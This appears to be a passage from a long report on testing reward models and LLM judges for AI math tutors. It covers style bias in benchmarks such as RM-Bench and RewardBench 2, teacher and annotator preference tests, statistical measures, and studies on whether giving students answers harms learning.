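In the easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, so a scorer that simply favors detail and formatting will get them right. In the normal comparisons, both answers have the same style. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer is more elaborate, so the scorer has to favor the correct answer despite its plainer style. The accuracy for each condition is the average of its three cells.

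In one example from the chat questions, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

If the reward model's scores are on a Bradley-Terry scale, which may not be true of this one, the correct sentence would beat the short wrong one about 50% of the time, and the longer wrong one would beat the correct sentence about 54% of the time. Pairwise accuracy ignores these margins and counts the 0.01-point lead as a full success, so the typical score difference is worth reporting too.

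Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The one with the highest overall accuracy, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 89.0% of the easy comparisons right, 74.7% of the normal ones and 46.6% of the hard ones. These figures combine chat, code, mathematics and safety. The model's average over all three conditions was 70.1%, although the paper's abstract calls the hard-condition figure of 46.6% an average.

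The results for mathematics alone varied much more. The table shows four of the reward models:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% | 60.6% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 64.9% | 68.2% | 67.4% | 66.8% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 88.1% | 50.9% | 13.9% | 51.0% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on the Nectar dataset | 32.1% | 47.8% | 63.6% | 47.9% |

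The Tulu model trained on Chatbot Arena votes did very well in the easy condition because it was responding to style, and it did no better than guessing when the styles matched. The Tulu model trained on Nectar has the opposite bias. It gives plainer answers higher scores, so it got the "easy" comparisons wrong most often. Fein and colleagues found a similar reversal in newer reward models, which gave padded solutions lower scores. A tester should therefore report both conditions with unequal styles and not assume that the one labelled "hard" will be harder.

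Converting each accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), gives a rough way to separate the influence of style from that of correctness. In mathematics, the Skywork model's log-odds are 1.95 when style favors the correct answer, 0.66 when the styles are equal, and −0.93 when style favors the wrong answer. Correctness alone therefore contributes 0.66, while style adds 1.3 or subtracts 1.6, about twice as much influence. For InternLM2-20B-Reward the log-odds are 0.61, 0.76 and 0.73, in the same order, so style made almost no difference.

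A separate correctness score doesn't necessarily help. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores an answer's correctness and verbosity separately. When Liu and colleagues plotted these scores for the math and code answers, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

RM-Bench varies style only in length and Markdown, and a tutoring test would need to vary tone too. For our student's equation, we would write a friendly and a plain version of each of two replies, one ending in x = 10 and the other in x = 28/3. The most revealing comparison is between the plain correct reply and the friendly wrong one.

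### One correct answer among four

RewardBench 2 gives the scorer four answers to each of its 183 math prompts instead of two, and only one is correct. The scorer gets the point only if it scores the correct answer highest, so guessing gives 25%. The leading reward model in Malik and colleagues' table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, got 77.6%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, got 89.8%.

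These percentages are not comparable with pairwise accuracy, because the correct answer must outscore three wrong answers instead of one. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow two bell curves of equal width, 77.6% on this test means the correct answer scores higher in about 90% of pairs, and 89.8% means it does so in about 96%.

A confidence interval helps show which differences could be due to chance. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. With 183 questions, that is about 6 points either side of the reward model's 77.6% and 4 points either side of Gemini's 89.8%. Gemini's lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the reward model's lead over Claude Opus 4 as a judge (74.9%) could be.

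In a test like RM-Bench, the nine comparisons for one question are related, so the sample size n is the number of questions, not the number of comparisons. A simple solution is to average the results within each question and calculate the confidence interval from those averages.

LLM judges often give several answers the same grade, so a test also needs a rule for ties. Malik and colleagues had judges grade each answer from 1 to 10, and gave half a point if the correct answer tied with one other for the top grade. They also had the judges pick the best of the four answers directly, and reported whichever method gave the higher result, which slightly inflates the published judge figures.

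A reward model's skill at mathematics seems to carry over from the language model it is built on. Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, the best one built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that is good at math, got 71.6% on the math prompts. The best one built on a Llama model ten times the size got 69.9%. The gap is well within the margin of error, but a much smaller model would not normally score as well as a larger one. We would expect this result if a reward model has to work out the answer to a problem in order to score a response.

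Reward models improved quickly after RM-Bench came out. In July 2025, the Skywork developers, Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one that made RM-Bench), published results on both benchmarks for their second series of reward models. The RM-Bench columns below again combine all four subjects.

| Reward model | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard | RewardBench 2 math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
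| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 62.8% |
| V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 71.6% |
| V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 77.0% |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 77.6% |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 83.1% |

In less than a year, the hard-condition accuracy of the reward model with the best overall result rose from 46.6% to 93.5%. The 2024 result therefore no longer fairly describes reward models in general, though a published score may still come from an older model.

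The progress in mathematics was smaller. V2-Llama-3.1-8B and V2-Qwen3-8B learned from the same data, and the Llama model beat the Qwen model by 16 points in the hard condition but by less than a point on the RewardBench 2 math prompts. Much of the 16-point gap may therefore come from resistance to style or from other subjects. Even the smallest model, which barely beat guessing in the hard condition, did better on the math prompts than the 2024 model. A high RM-Bench total is not a good substitute for a math result.

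In the 2026 tests by Fein and colleagues, the newer reward models still got about a fifth of ordinary school-math pairs wrong.

### Choosing from 32 answers

A scorer that does well with two or four answers may do worse with many more, since a larger set is more likely to include a wrong answer that it overrates. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training an AI model with a reward model.) One part of the benchmark is a set of 16,038 human votes between chatbot answers. The other uses questions from five existing tests with checkable answers, including competition mathematics.

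For the checkable questions, four AI models each gave 32 answers per question, and a program marked them, so the errors are mistakes the models made themselves. The researchers generally dropped questions where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, to exclude lucky guesses and very easy questions. The models got the remaining questions right only some of the time, so a scorer's accuracy on them may differ from its accuracy in everyday use.

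Frick and colleagues calculated several measures from the 32 scores:

- **Pairwise accuracy.** They drew five pairs per question, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.
- **Area under the ROC curve.** They rescaled the scores for each question to run from 0 to 1 and then pooled all the questions. The area is the probability that a random correct answer from the pool scores higher than a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The pooled answers come from different questions, which makes this a test of whether a common cut-off could separate right from wrong.
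- **Best-of-K curves.** The scorer picks its favorite from K answers, and the curve shows how often the pick is correct as K rises from 1 to 32.

Suppose an AI model gets a question right 30% of the time. Picking one of its K answers at random gives a correct answer 30% of the time, whatever K is. A perfect scorer succeeds whenever at least one of the K answers is correct, which has probability 1 − 0.7^K, or 76% for K = 4 and 94% for K = 8. A useful scorer's best-of-K curve should lie between these two. If the curve rises and then falls, adding answers has started to do harm, because the top-scored answer is increasingly a wrong one that the scorer overrates. Frick and colleagues saw this with many reward models on coding questions. They recorded each curve's highest point as well as its end point, since a scorer can be useful for choosing from eight answers and worse for choosing from 32.

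On the math pairs, the most accurate reward model, Athene-RM-70B, got 79%, while a baseline that scored answers by their length got 50%. The LLM judges' results depended more on their instructions than on which model was judging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 86% with instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark but only 63% with those from the AlpacaEval benchmark, and GPT-4o mini got 81% and 64%. Instructions mattered more here than in studies Gehrmann cites, where making them more detailed made little difference to judges. A test result for an LLM judge therefore applies only to the instructions used in the test.

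The researchers then tested which measures predicted the outcome of training. They used nine reward models to train nine copies of a small Llama model and collected 12,190 votes comparing the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor. The correctness measures predicted the outcome less well, though mathematics was the most informative of the five subjects, and the area under the ROC curve was more reliable than the other correctness measures. A reward model's result in its weakest categories tended to be a better predictor than its average.

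The best correlations were between about 0.77 and 0.80. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The outcome being predicted was popularity, so the experiment can't show which measure best predicts whether a trained model gets its mathematics right. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the votes for style, the human-vote measures became slightly less predictive and the correctness measures did not change. The experiment gives a school that cares about correct answers no reason to prefer the human-vote test.

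Malik and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an experiment in which 113 reward models chose the best of 16 answers on seven tests, most of which have checkable answers. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with its results on these tests, and its score on the math section was especially informative about its math and coding results.

The results of training were harder to predict. Before training, the AI model averaged 54.1 across a set of tests. Training with a reward model that scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 raised that average only to 54.5, while training with one that scored 49.8 raised it to 60.2. The lower-scoring reward model was built from the same language model it was helping to train, which the researchers think explains much of the difference. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a better guide to how well a reward model will judge finished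 answers than to how well it will work in training.

### Which wrong answers get through

A quicker check is to compare an AI model's solutions with existing reference solutions. Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* to choose a reward model for building training data. They used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with 1,319 in its test portion. For each problem, a reward model scored both an AI model's solution and the reference, and they counted the wrong solutions that scored above the reference. For the best reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, the figure was 3.11% on GSM8K and 2.76% on 4,919 problems from MetaMathQA, a harder collection.

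This percentage appears to be a share of all problems, including those the AI model solved correctly, so it probably doesn't mean that the score is 97% accurate. The Llama model that Dokmeci and colleagues were improving gets about 24% of GSM8K problems wrong. If the solutions came from that model, about 13% of the wrong ones outscored the reference. Anyone repeating the audit should divide by the number of wrong solutions. The AI model also didn't write the reference solutions, so their style differs from its own, and the audit can't distinguish a missed error from a style bias.

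Formal proofs allow a stricter test, because a computer can check every step. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 pairs of correct and incorrect proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Most of the errors were inserted deliberately. The researchers tested language models as judges, not reward models that return a single number. In the main comparison, a judge saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and got the point only if it chose the correct proof both times. Random guessing would score about 25%, and always choosing the first proof would score 0%.

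The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.5, got 59.8%. It had also written the planted errors, which may have helped it to recognize them. The results by type of error show how much an average can conceal:

| Type of incorrect proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small change to a correct proof | 46% | 44% | 28% |
| Failed proof with comments defending it | 52% | 44% | 34% |
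| Python code in place of a Lean proof | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| A mistake typical of AI provers | 50% | 18% | 12% |
| Long, elaborate and wrong | 60% | 20% | 2% |

CompassJudger's average of 35% is somewhat better than guessing because of the Python cases, where a judge only has to notice the wrong programming language. On the long, elaborate proofs, it almost never chose the correct one in both orders.

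Running both orders also showed that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, nearly always chose the first proof. It chose the correct proof 95% of the time when that proof came first and 10% when it came second. Other specialist provers did poorly too. A scorer's ability in mathematics helps, but being able to write proofs doesn't make a model good at comparing them. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better, but running each pair in both orders and breaking the results down by error type takes little effort.

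### Reading a result

Most published accuracy figures are averages over several subjects. The 2024 Skywork model scored 70.1% overall on RM-Bench, but 95.7% on safety, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. Someone choosing a math tutor needs the mathematics figure, split by style if possible.

Even a score with perfect pairwise accuracy can rank the less accurate of two AI models higher. Suppose the score is 2 points lower for every wrong reply. Tutor A is wrong in 5% of its replies and tutor B in 1%, so the errors put B ahead by 0.08 points on average. If A's layout adds 0.1 points per reply, A scores higher overall, even though every wrong reply lost points. A pairwise test with matched styles shows whether an error lowers the score when everything else is equal. Real tutors rarely match in everything else, and when errors are rare, small differences in style can outweigh them.

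Benchmark results may also fail to carry over to tutoring because a tutor's replies are so different from benchmark solutions. Most math benchmarks pair a self-contained question with complete solutions, and the errors usually show up in the final answer. A tutor's reply may be two sentences about something the student wrote, with no final answer to check. A benchmark without student messages can't test for errors like LearnLM's misquotation of a student. The student's message often includes a wrong answer too, and Fein and colleagues found that this can lead a reward model to score a reply that agrees with it above a correct one. RewardBench 2 is somewhat closer to real use because people wrote its math prompts for a chatbot, but those prompts are still mostly requests for an answer.

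A tutoring test therefore needs its own pairs of replies, and both replies in a pair should do the same job. The correct hint for our student is to substitute x = 5 into 3(x − 4) and 3x − 4 and compare the results. A wrong version could add that both equal 11. Both replies are hints of about the same length, so a difference in score should come from the mathematics. Pairing the wrong hint with the full solution would be less useful, because the solution might score higher just for being complete. Another pair could compare "Yes, x = 22/3 is right" with "No, x = 22/3 isn't right", to test whether agreeing with the student raises the score.

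With 200 such pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. That is precise enough to distinguish a score that detects most errors from one that is no better than chance, but choosing between two good scorers would take many more pairs.

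## How to test whether a score notices poor teaching

Anyone can check an answer such as x = 28/3 by putting it into the equation. But a correct full solution may still be poor teaching if the student only needed a hint, so testers need another way to decide which reply taught better. They can instruct a tutor to teach in one set of conversations and only to be helpful in another, or they can ask people to choose between replies. They then check whether the score is higher for the teaching conversations or the chosen replies. Neither method checks whether a student learned anything, so testers also need evidence that hints teach better than answers, which most of the labels assume.

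### One model, two sets of instructions

If two tutors run on different AI models, their scores could differ because of their mathematics, their writing or their teaching. Running the same model under two policies, or sets of instructions, removes most of that ambiguity. Under a conversational policy the model behaves like an ordinary chatbot, and under a teaching policy it tries to get the student to do the work.

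Suppose a developer builds a tutor on one AI model, has it talk to a simulated student, and collects 200 tutor turns under each policy. An LLM judge scores every turn twice, once for general helpfulness and once against a teaching rubric.

A statistic called Cliff's delta measures how well a score separates the two policies. It compares every turn from one policy with every turn from the other:

δ = P(teaching turn scores higher) − P(teaching turn scores lower)

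Suppose three teaching turns score 7, 8 and 9, and three conversational turns score 7, 8 and 8. Pairing each teaching turn with each conversational turn gives nine comparisons. The teaching turn scores higher in four, lower in two and the same in three, so δ = (4 − 2)/9 = 0.22. A δ of 0 means that neither policy tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means that every turn from one policy outscores every turn from the other. δ doesn't depend on the size of each difference, which suits LLM judges because their grades often bunch at a few values.

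Suppose the delta is only 0.10 on the developer's helpfulness scores but 1.0 on the teaching rubric. A delta of 0.10 means that a turn from the higher-scoring policy beats a turn from the other 55% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Someone who saw only the helpfulness scores could therefore hardly tell which tutor was teaching.

Even the delta of 0.10 might be due to chance. With 200 turns per policy, its standard error is about 0.06, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.21. The interval would be somewhat wider if it accounted for turns from the same conversation being related.

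A perfect result for the teaching rubric would show that the two policies produced clearly different behavior, so the helpfulness scores had a difference to detect. It wouldn't show that the teaching policy taught better, because a rubric that gives credit for asking questions will favor a tutor instructed to ask them. Tests with a simulated student can't show that either.

A second judge might also score the other policy as slightly more helpful. The developer could then report that teaching made the tutor more helpful or less helpful, depending on the judge. Some reversals will happen by chance when the true difference is close to zero, but that is also a reason not to publish the difference as a finding. A claim that new instructions made a tutor more helpful needs scores from at least two judges.

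When the scorer is a reward model, it is safer to compare the two policies on a fixed set of unfinished conversations. The AI model writes the next turn of each conversation under each policy, and the two scores are compared. In full conversations, the policies would lead to different prompts after the first turn, and a reward model's scores depend partly on the prompt. Hints are usually shorter than solutions, so length bias alone could still produce a difference in score.

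The teaching instructions also have to work. Ai2, an AI research institute, found in its TutorMoments project that models told only to "tutor well" tend to give too much help. With vague instructions, both tutors might hand over the answer, and we could then learn nothing about the score from a delta near zero.

### People choosing between tutor replies

The other design needs replies that people have compared. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Kseniia Petukhova and Ekaterina Kochmar) uses replies from MRBench, a public collection introduced in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024). MRBench has 192 conversations in which a student has made a mistake, mostly in mathematics, and 1,596 possible next replies from human tutors and seven AI models. Human annotators labelled each reply on eight dimensions, such as whether it locates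 the mistake, reveals the answer or makes clear what to do next.

Those labels don't determine which of two replies is better overall. One reply may be more encouraging while another gives a clearer next step. Petukhova and Kochmar therefore had four annotators compare replies in pairs. After a first round, the annotators discussed their choices and agreed on an order of priorities:

1. The reply is factually correct, doesn't contradict the student's answers and contains nothing irrelevant.
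2. It identifies the mistake and where it occurred.
3. It guides the student step by step and makes the next action clear. If that has already failed, giving the solution is better.
4. It addresses the student's main misunderstanding.
5. It doesn't reveal the final answer, although it may reveal the answer to a smaller step.
6. It is clear and connects to what the student said.

This list puts the friendly reply to our student last because its sum is wrong. The full solution and the hint are both correct and both deal with the bracket, so the hint ranks above the full solution on the third priority. The resulting order is hint, full solution, friendly reply, the reverse of their order under the invented reward-model scores given earlier (0.4, 1.5 and 2.0).

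The annotators' choices didn't always follow their list. In one conversation, a student answered 99 when asked for 6 times 9 + 2. One reply reminded the student to multiply before adding. The other was "Great try! What was your first step?" The annotators preferred the second reply because it got the student to reason, although it barely hints at a mistake and their list ranks identifying the mistake above scaffolding. Reasonable teachers could disagree about which reply is better.

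The annotators still agreed fairly well. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.72 overall and 0.62 on pairs whose MRBench labels were close.

The annotators judged 337 pairs with a clear winner. Petukhova and Kochmar extended these to 414 by inferring that A beat C if A beat B and B beat C. They then measured the pairwise accuracy of several reward models. With 414 pairs, an accuracy of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.024.

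| Reward model | Parameters | Pairwise accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 64% | 59–69% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 8 billion | 68% | 64–72% |
| Earlier tutoring model, from the MathTutorBench project | 1.5 billion | 69% | 65–73% |
| Petukhova and Kochmar's best model | 0.5 billion | 74% | 70–78% |

Skywork is the only pure helpfulness score here. RewardAnything takes a written principle along with the conversation, and in this test the principle asked for step-by-step hints instead of the final answer. Even so, it beat Skywork by only 4 points, which is within the margin of error. LLM judges did about as well, agreeing with the annotators on 58% to 66% of the 337 original pairs, depending on the model and the instructions.

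The difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points if we treat them as independent. The small tutoring model's 10-point lead over Skywork is about three standard errors, so it is probably not luck. Its 6-point lead over RewardAnything is just under two standard errors, and its 5-point lead over the earlier tutoring model is about one and a half. All the models scored the same pairs, so a paired test would be more exact, but Petukhova and Kochmar report paired tests only against another version of their own model.

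The 74% figure may also be somewhat too high. They tried many mixtures of training data, got accuracies from 67% to 74%, and picked the best using this same test. Two larger models trained on the winning mixtures reached only 68% to 70%. If the mixtures had caused the gain, we would expect the larger models to show some of it too.

The effective sample is also smaller than 414 pairs, because the pairs come from only about 25 conversations, with about 17 pairs in each. Each of the four annotators worked on ten conversations, five of which all four shared. If results for pairs from the same conversation have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error grows from 0.024 to 0.038, and the lead over Skywork shrinks from three standard errors to two. Someone building a new test would learn more from 200 conversations with two pairs each than from 25 conversations with 16 pairs each.

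In this test, a good general reward model agrees with these annotators more often than chance but disagrees on about a third of the pairs. A tiny model trained for this task probably does better. The results don't show how the other models rank.

We also can't tell from the 64% which faults Skywork misses. It could be good at rejecting incoherent replies and bad at noticing when a reply reveals the answer. Testing it on pairs like those Petukhova and Kochmar made for training would give a separate accuracy for each kind of fault. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite good tutor replies so that each became worse in one respect, for instance by revealing the answer or making the next step unclear. This produced 578 pairs for each kind of fault. Two people who checked samples of the wider synthetic dataset, which also included improved replies, agreed with its rankings 97% and 92% of the time. Deliberate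 faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, as they were with factual errors, so the accuracies would probably be somewhat too high.

What a test shows also depends on how bad the worse reply is. On a different test, which pairs experts' replies with those of novice tutors, the small model and the earlier tutoring model both got 83%. The novices often wrote little more than "try again" or "check your answer", so a scorer could do well on this test without being good at judging teaching.

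### When teachers do the choosing

The four annotators all had at least a master's degree in language technology or computer science. They were not teachers, and Petukhova and Kochmar acknowledge that teachers might set different priorities.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, used a test set of 1,000 pairs of replies from real educational applications. Professional teachers with expertise in the subject picked the better reply in each pair. They didn't know which model had written which reply, and the order was random. The pairs covered Chinese language arts and English, but not mathematics.

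General scorers did poorly at matching the teachers' judgments. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a close relative of the 2024 model in the RM-Bench results, matched them 56.5% of the time (95% interval, 53% to 60%). The best LLM judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, matched them 60.1% of the time, and ProbeRM, the reward model that Wang and colleagues developed, reached 64.4%.

The Skywork model that agreed with teachers 56.5% of the time here got 71.5% on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives roughly 25%. A strong result on a general benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a reward model will agree with teachers. The higher figure of 64% on the MRBench pairs doesn't show that teachers are harder to predict than computer scientists, because the subjects differ and the MRBench test used a newer Skywork model.

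ProbeRM's lead is not evidence that it can recognize good teaching, either. It averages five scores, for accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. A language model derived these criteria from general preference data, and one of them favors an answer that supplies the solution or calculation the user requested. Such criteria might well favor giving our student the full solution to the equation. The teachers chose the reply that was better overall, so they may have judged many of the pairs on general quality.

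Some results in the same test look worse than they are because Wang and colleagues counted ties, refusals and unreadable verdicts as errors. A judge that often calls a tie can score well below the 50% expected from guessing without systematically preferring the worse reply. One small LLM judge got only 16.1%. Testers should report ties separately.

### Does giving the answer harm learning?

A teacher who chooses between two replies is still predicting which one will help the student more, and researchers often don't check such predictions. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutors. They found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any later outcome for the learner or the task. Most rubrics for good tutoring are therefore based on educational theory rather than on evidence that students learn more from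 higher-scoring replies.

Part of the difficulty is that students want different kinds of help. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 AI models tutor simulated students in mathematics. Some students preferred to try a problem with a hint, and others to see a demonstration first. The tutors had to pick up these preferences from the conversation. An LLM judge then graded how well each tutor had met the preferences the student expressed.

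The models' average grade out of 100 was 75.3 with students who wanted hints and 86.6 with students who wanted demonstrations, and all 20 models did better with the second group. The gap was the same size when Deng and colleagues included only problems where every conversation reached a correct conclusion, so mathematical errors don't explain it. In one example, both students got the right sum, but the tutor set up the whole problem for the student who wanted a hint and left only the final calculation. For our student, that would be like saying "the equation becomes 3x = 30, so what is x?"

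These results show that an AI model can get the mathematics right and still take over work that a student asked to do, and that one student can welcome a demonstration that another doesn't want. But the students were simulated, and what they wanted isn't necessarily what would have taught them most.

Lee and Park's study of university students includes real exam results. They graded each AI reply on a five-level scale, from no real assistance to a complete solution. About 55% of the replies gave a complete solution, and 40% explained an approach that the student still had to apply. Only 43 replies were hints, so the study can't show much about hints. The AI model's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant, so these replies are roughly what a student gets from an ordinary chatbot.

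The students took three exams without AI. Earlier grades and the kinds of messages students sent explained 12% to 30% of the variation in exam scores. The average level of help explained only a further 1 to 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. More help went with slightly higher scores on two exams and slightly lower scores on the third.

By adjusting for the messages that students sent, Lee and Park may have removed part of any effect that the help had on learning, because the level of help can affect what students write next. Students most often asked the AI model to write something else after a complete solution, and most often asked a conceptual question after an explanation. Lee and Park don't claim to have measured a causal effect.

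The best evidence of harm comes from the Turkish experiment mentioned earlier, which involved nearly a thousand high school students (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, teachers first reviewed a topic. Whole classrooms were then randomly assigned to practise the same problems with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a GPT-4 tutor designed to protect learning, or without AI. Afterwards, everyone took an exam without help.

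| Practice condition | Grade on practice problems, compared with no AI | Exam result, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 chatbot | 48% higher | 0.19 standard deviations lower (a 17% lower grade) |
| GPT-4 tutor | 127% higher | 0.01 standard deviations lower |

The exam differences in standard deviations come from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of such trials. The experiment resembles the two-policy test because both tools used GPT-4 with different instructions, but it has real students and an exam in place of a judge. The instructions to withhold direct answers seem to have prevented nearly all the harm, though teachers' other contributions to the tutor's instructions may also have helped. Students with the tutor still learned no more than students without AI, even though their practice grades more than doubled.

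Only the exam showed that students who used the ordinary chatbot had learned less. Their practice grades had gone up. In surveys, they said they didn't think the chatbot had made them learn less, according to The Hechinger Report. Even high-achieving students were too optimistic about what they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where two of the researchers work. A helpfulness score fitted to these students' opinions would not have shown the loss.

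*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes similar results from three experiments. AI assistance improved people's performance on math and reading tasks, then left them less persistent and less successful when they had to work alone. But a tutor designed for teaching is not always better than a chatbot. In another trial, covered by *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students used either ChatGPT or an AI tutor called Iris. Both groups did better on the exercise than students without AI, but neither learned more. The Iris group's learning gain was 0.07 standard deviations lower than that of students without AI, and the ChatGPT group's was 0.01 lower.

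Complete solutions can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people who practised mathematics with ChatGPT's worked solutions, with help written by human tutors, or with no help. Those who saw ChatGPT's solutions improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. (The 17% is an improvement over the course of the experiment, so we can't set it against the 17% loss in the Turkish exam grades.)

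Solutions may have helped in one experiment and hurt in the other because students used them differently. Bastani and colleagues think their students used the chatbot as a "crutch", getting answers to practice problems instead of working on them. A student who reads a solution to learn a method, then applies it to another problem, is still practising. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the harm depends on what the student does with the solution, which a score for a single tutor turn can't reflect.

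A score that favors hints doesn't necessarily measure teaching. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to randomly assign students to several AI tutors, measure how much each group learned, and check whether the score ranks the tutors in the same order. *StudentBench* (2026) describes an experiment that could supply the learning data. Students preparing for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools, took a test, had an hour of tutoring from a randomly assigned human or AI model, and took another test with different questions. Average gains from AI and human tutoring were equivalent.

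Such a check would need a fair number of tutors who differ in how well they teach. With four tutors, a score unrelated to learning would still rank them correctly one time in 24. If all the tutors taught about equally well, there would be no reliable order to predict.

### When the answer is the better reply

Giving the answer is sometimes clearly reasonable, even for a tutor whose aim is learning. The MRBench annotators preferred a solution once scaffolding had failed. Human tutors in the UK classroom trial made similar decisions when they reviewed LearnLM's drafts. One says in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* that students "quite often" became frustrated with the questions and lost interest, so the tutor overrode the draft. LearnLM would also ask students to explain answers they already had right, when they just wanted to move on.

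That trial suggests that a good tutor has to know when to stop asking questions, but it isn't an argument against questions in general. Students helped by LearnLM, under supervision, got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students helped by human tutors alone. The difference has a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 12.5 points, so the questioning may have helped or made no difference.

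A test of a score should therefore include conversations in which the fuller reply is better. For the equation 3(x − 4) = 18, the pairs could look like this:

| What has happened so far | Better reply | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|
| The student has just written 3x − 4 = 18 for the first time | A hint about the first step | The full solution |
| The student has made the same mistake after two hints | A worked example with a similar equation, then a return to this one | A third hint like the others |
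| The student asked to see an example before trying | The worked example | A hint about the first step |
| The student has found x = 10 with correct working and asks if it is right | "Yes, that's right" | A question about why the first step works |

Teachers should check these labels, and some will disagree with them. The second row is especially debatable, because a different kind of hint might work where two others failed. Pairs on which teachers split evenly are best left out, since they have no majority label to test the score against.

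The first and third rows use nearly the same replies, but the preferred reply is reversed. Comparing them tests whether the score depends on the student's situation or always favors one kind of reply. A scorer that always ranks a worked solution above a hint gets the third row right and the first row wrong, while one that always ranks the hint higher does the opposite. Both would get 50% on the two rows combined, so testers should report each row separately. With 50 pairs in each row, the margin of error is at most about 14 points, which is small enough to detect a scorer that always makes the same choice.

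## Direct measures of correctness and teaching to use beside the score

A school can measure correctness and teaching directly instead of inferring them from a helpfulness score. The cheapest method is to use a program that compares an answer with a known result. Such programs are fast and consistent, but they cannot check a reply that has no final answer. Language models and teachers can assess any kind of reply, but they cost more and are less consistent.

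### Answer checkers

An answer checker is a program or procedure that determines whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a known result or running a test. For our student's equation, a checker could substitute the tutor's value of x into 3(x − 4) and test whether the result is 18. The answer in the full solution, x = 10, passes, and the answer in the friendly reply, x = 28/3, fails.

Most checkers compare the answer with a stored one. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical procedure. A program extracts the final answer from the text, and a tool called Math-Verify converts it to a standard form. If that form matches the stored answer exactly, the program accepts the answer. Otherwise Math-Verify tests whether the two expressions are equivalent, as 10 and 20/2 are.

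Checkers of this kind rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one, usually because of odd formatting or because the problem has several answers, according to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). A raw pass rate therefore tends to understate an AI model's accuracy. Complicated answers make this much worse. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that Math-Verify gave the right verdict on only 5.95% of 168 test cases. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the set probably consists mainly of answers that such tools misjudge. School algebra is much easier to check. Where false rejections are a problem, a language model can re-examine just the answers that the program rejected, as in *From Accuracy to Robustness*.

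Running a checker takes almost no compute, but someone has to supply the correct answer to every question. A school can do that for a fixed set of exercises, but it is harder when students type in their own homework questions.

A checker for tutoring also needs a third verdict, "no final answer". Suppose a tutor sends 100 replies, of which 60 are hints, 39 give a correct final answer and one gives a wrong one. Its accuracy on the 40 replies with a final answer is 97.5%. If the checker counts a missing answer as wrong, the figure drops to 39%, and a tutor that never gives hints looks far more accurate.

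### Errors in replies without a final answer

A tutor can mislead a student without stating any final answer. Suppose the tutor told our student, "3x − 4 = 18 is a good start. What should you do next?" The reply contains no value of x to check, but it confirms the student's mistake.

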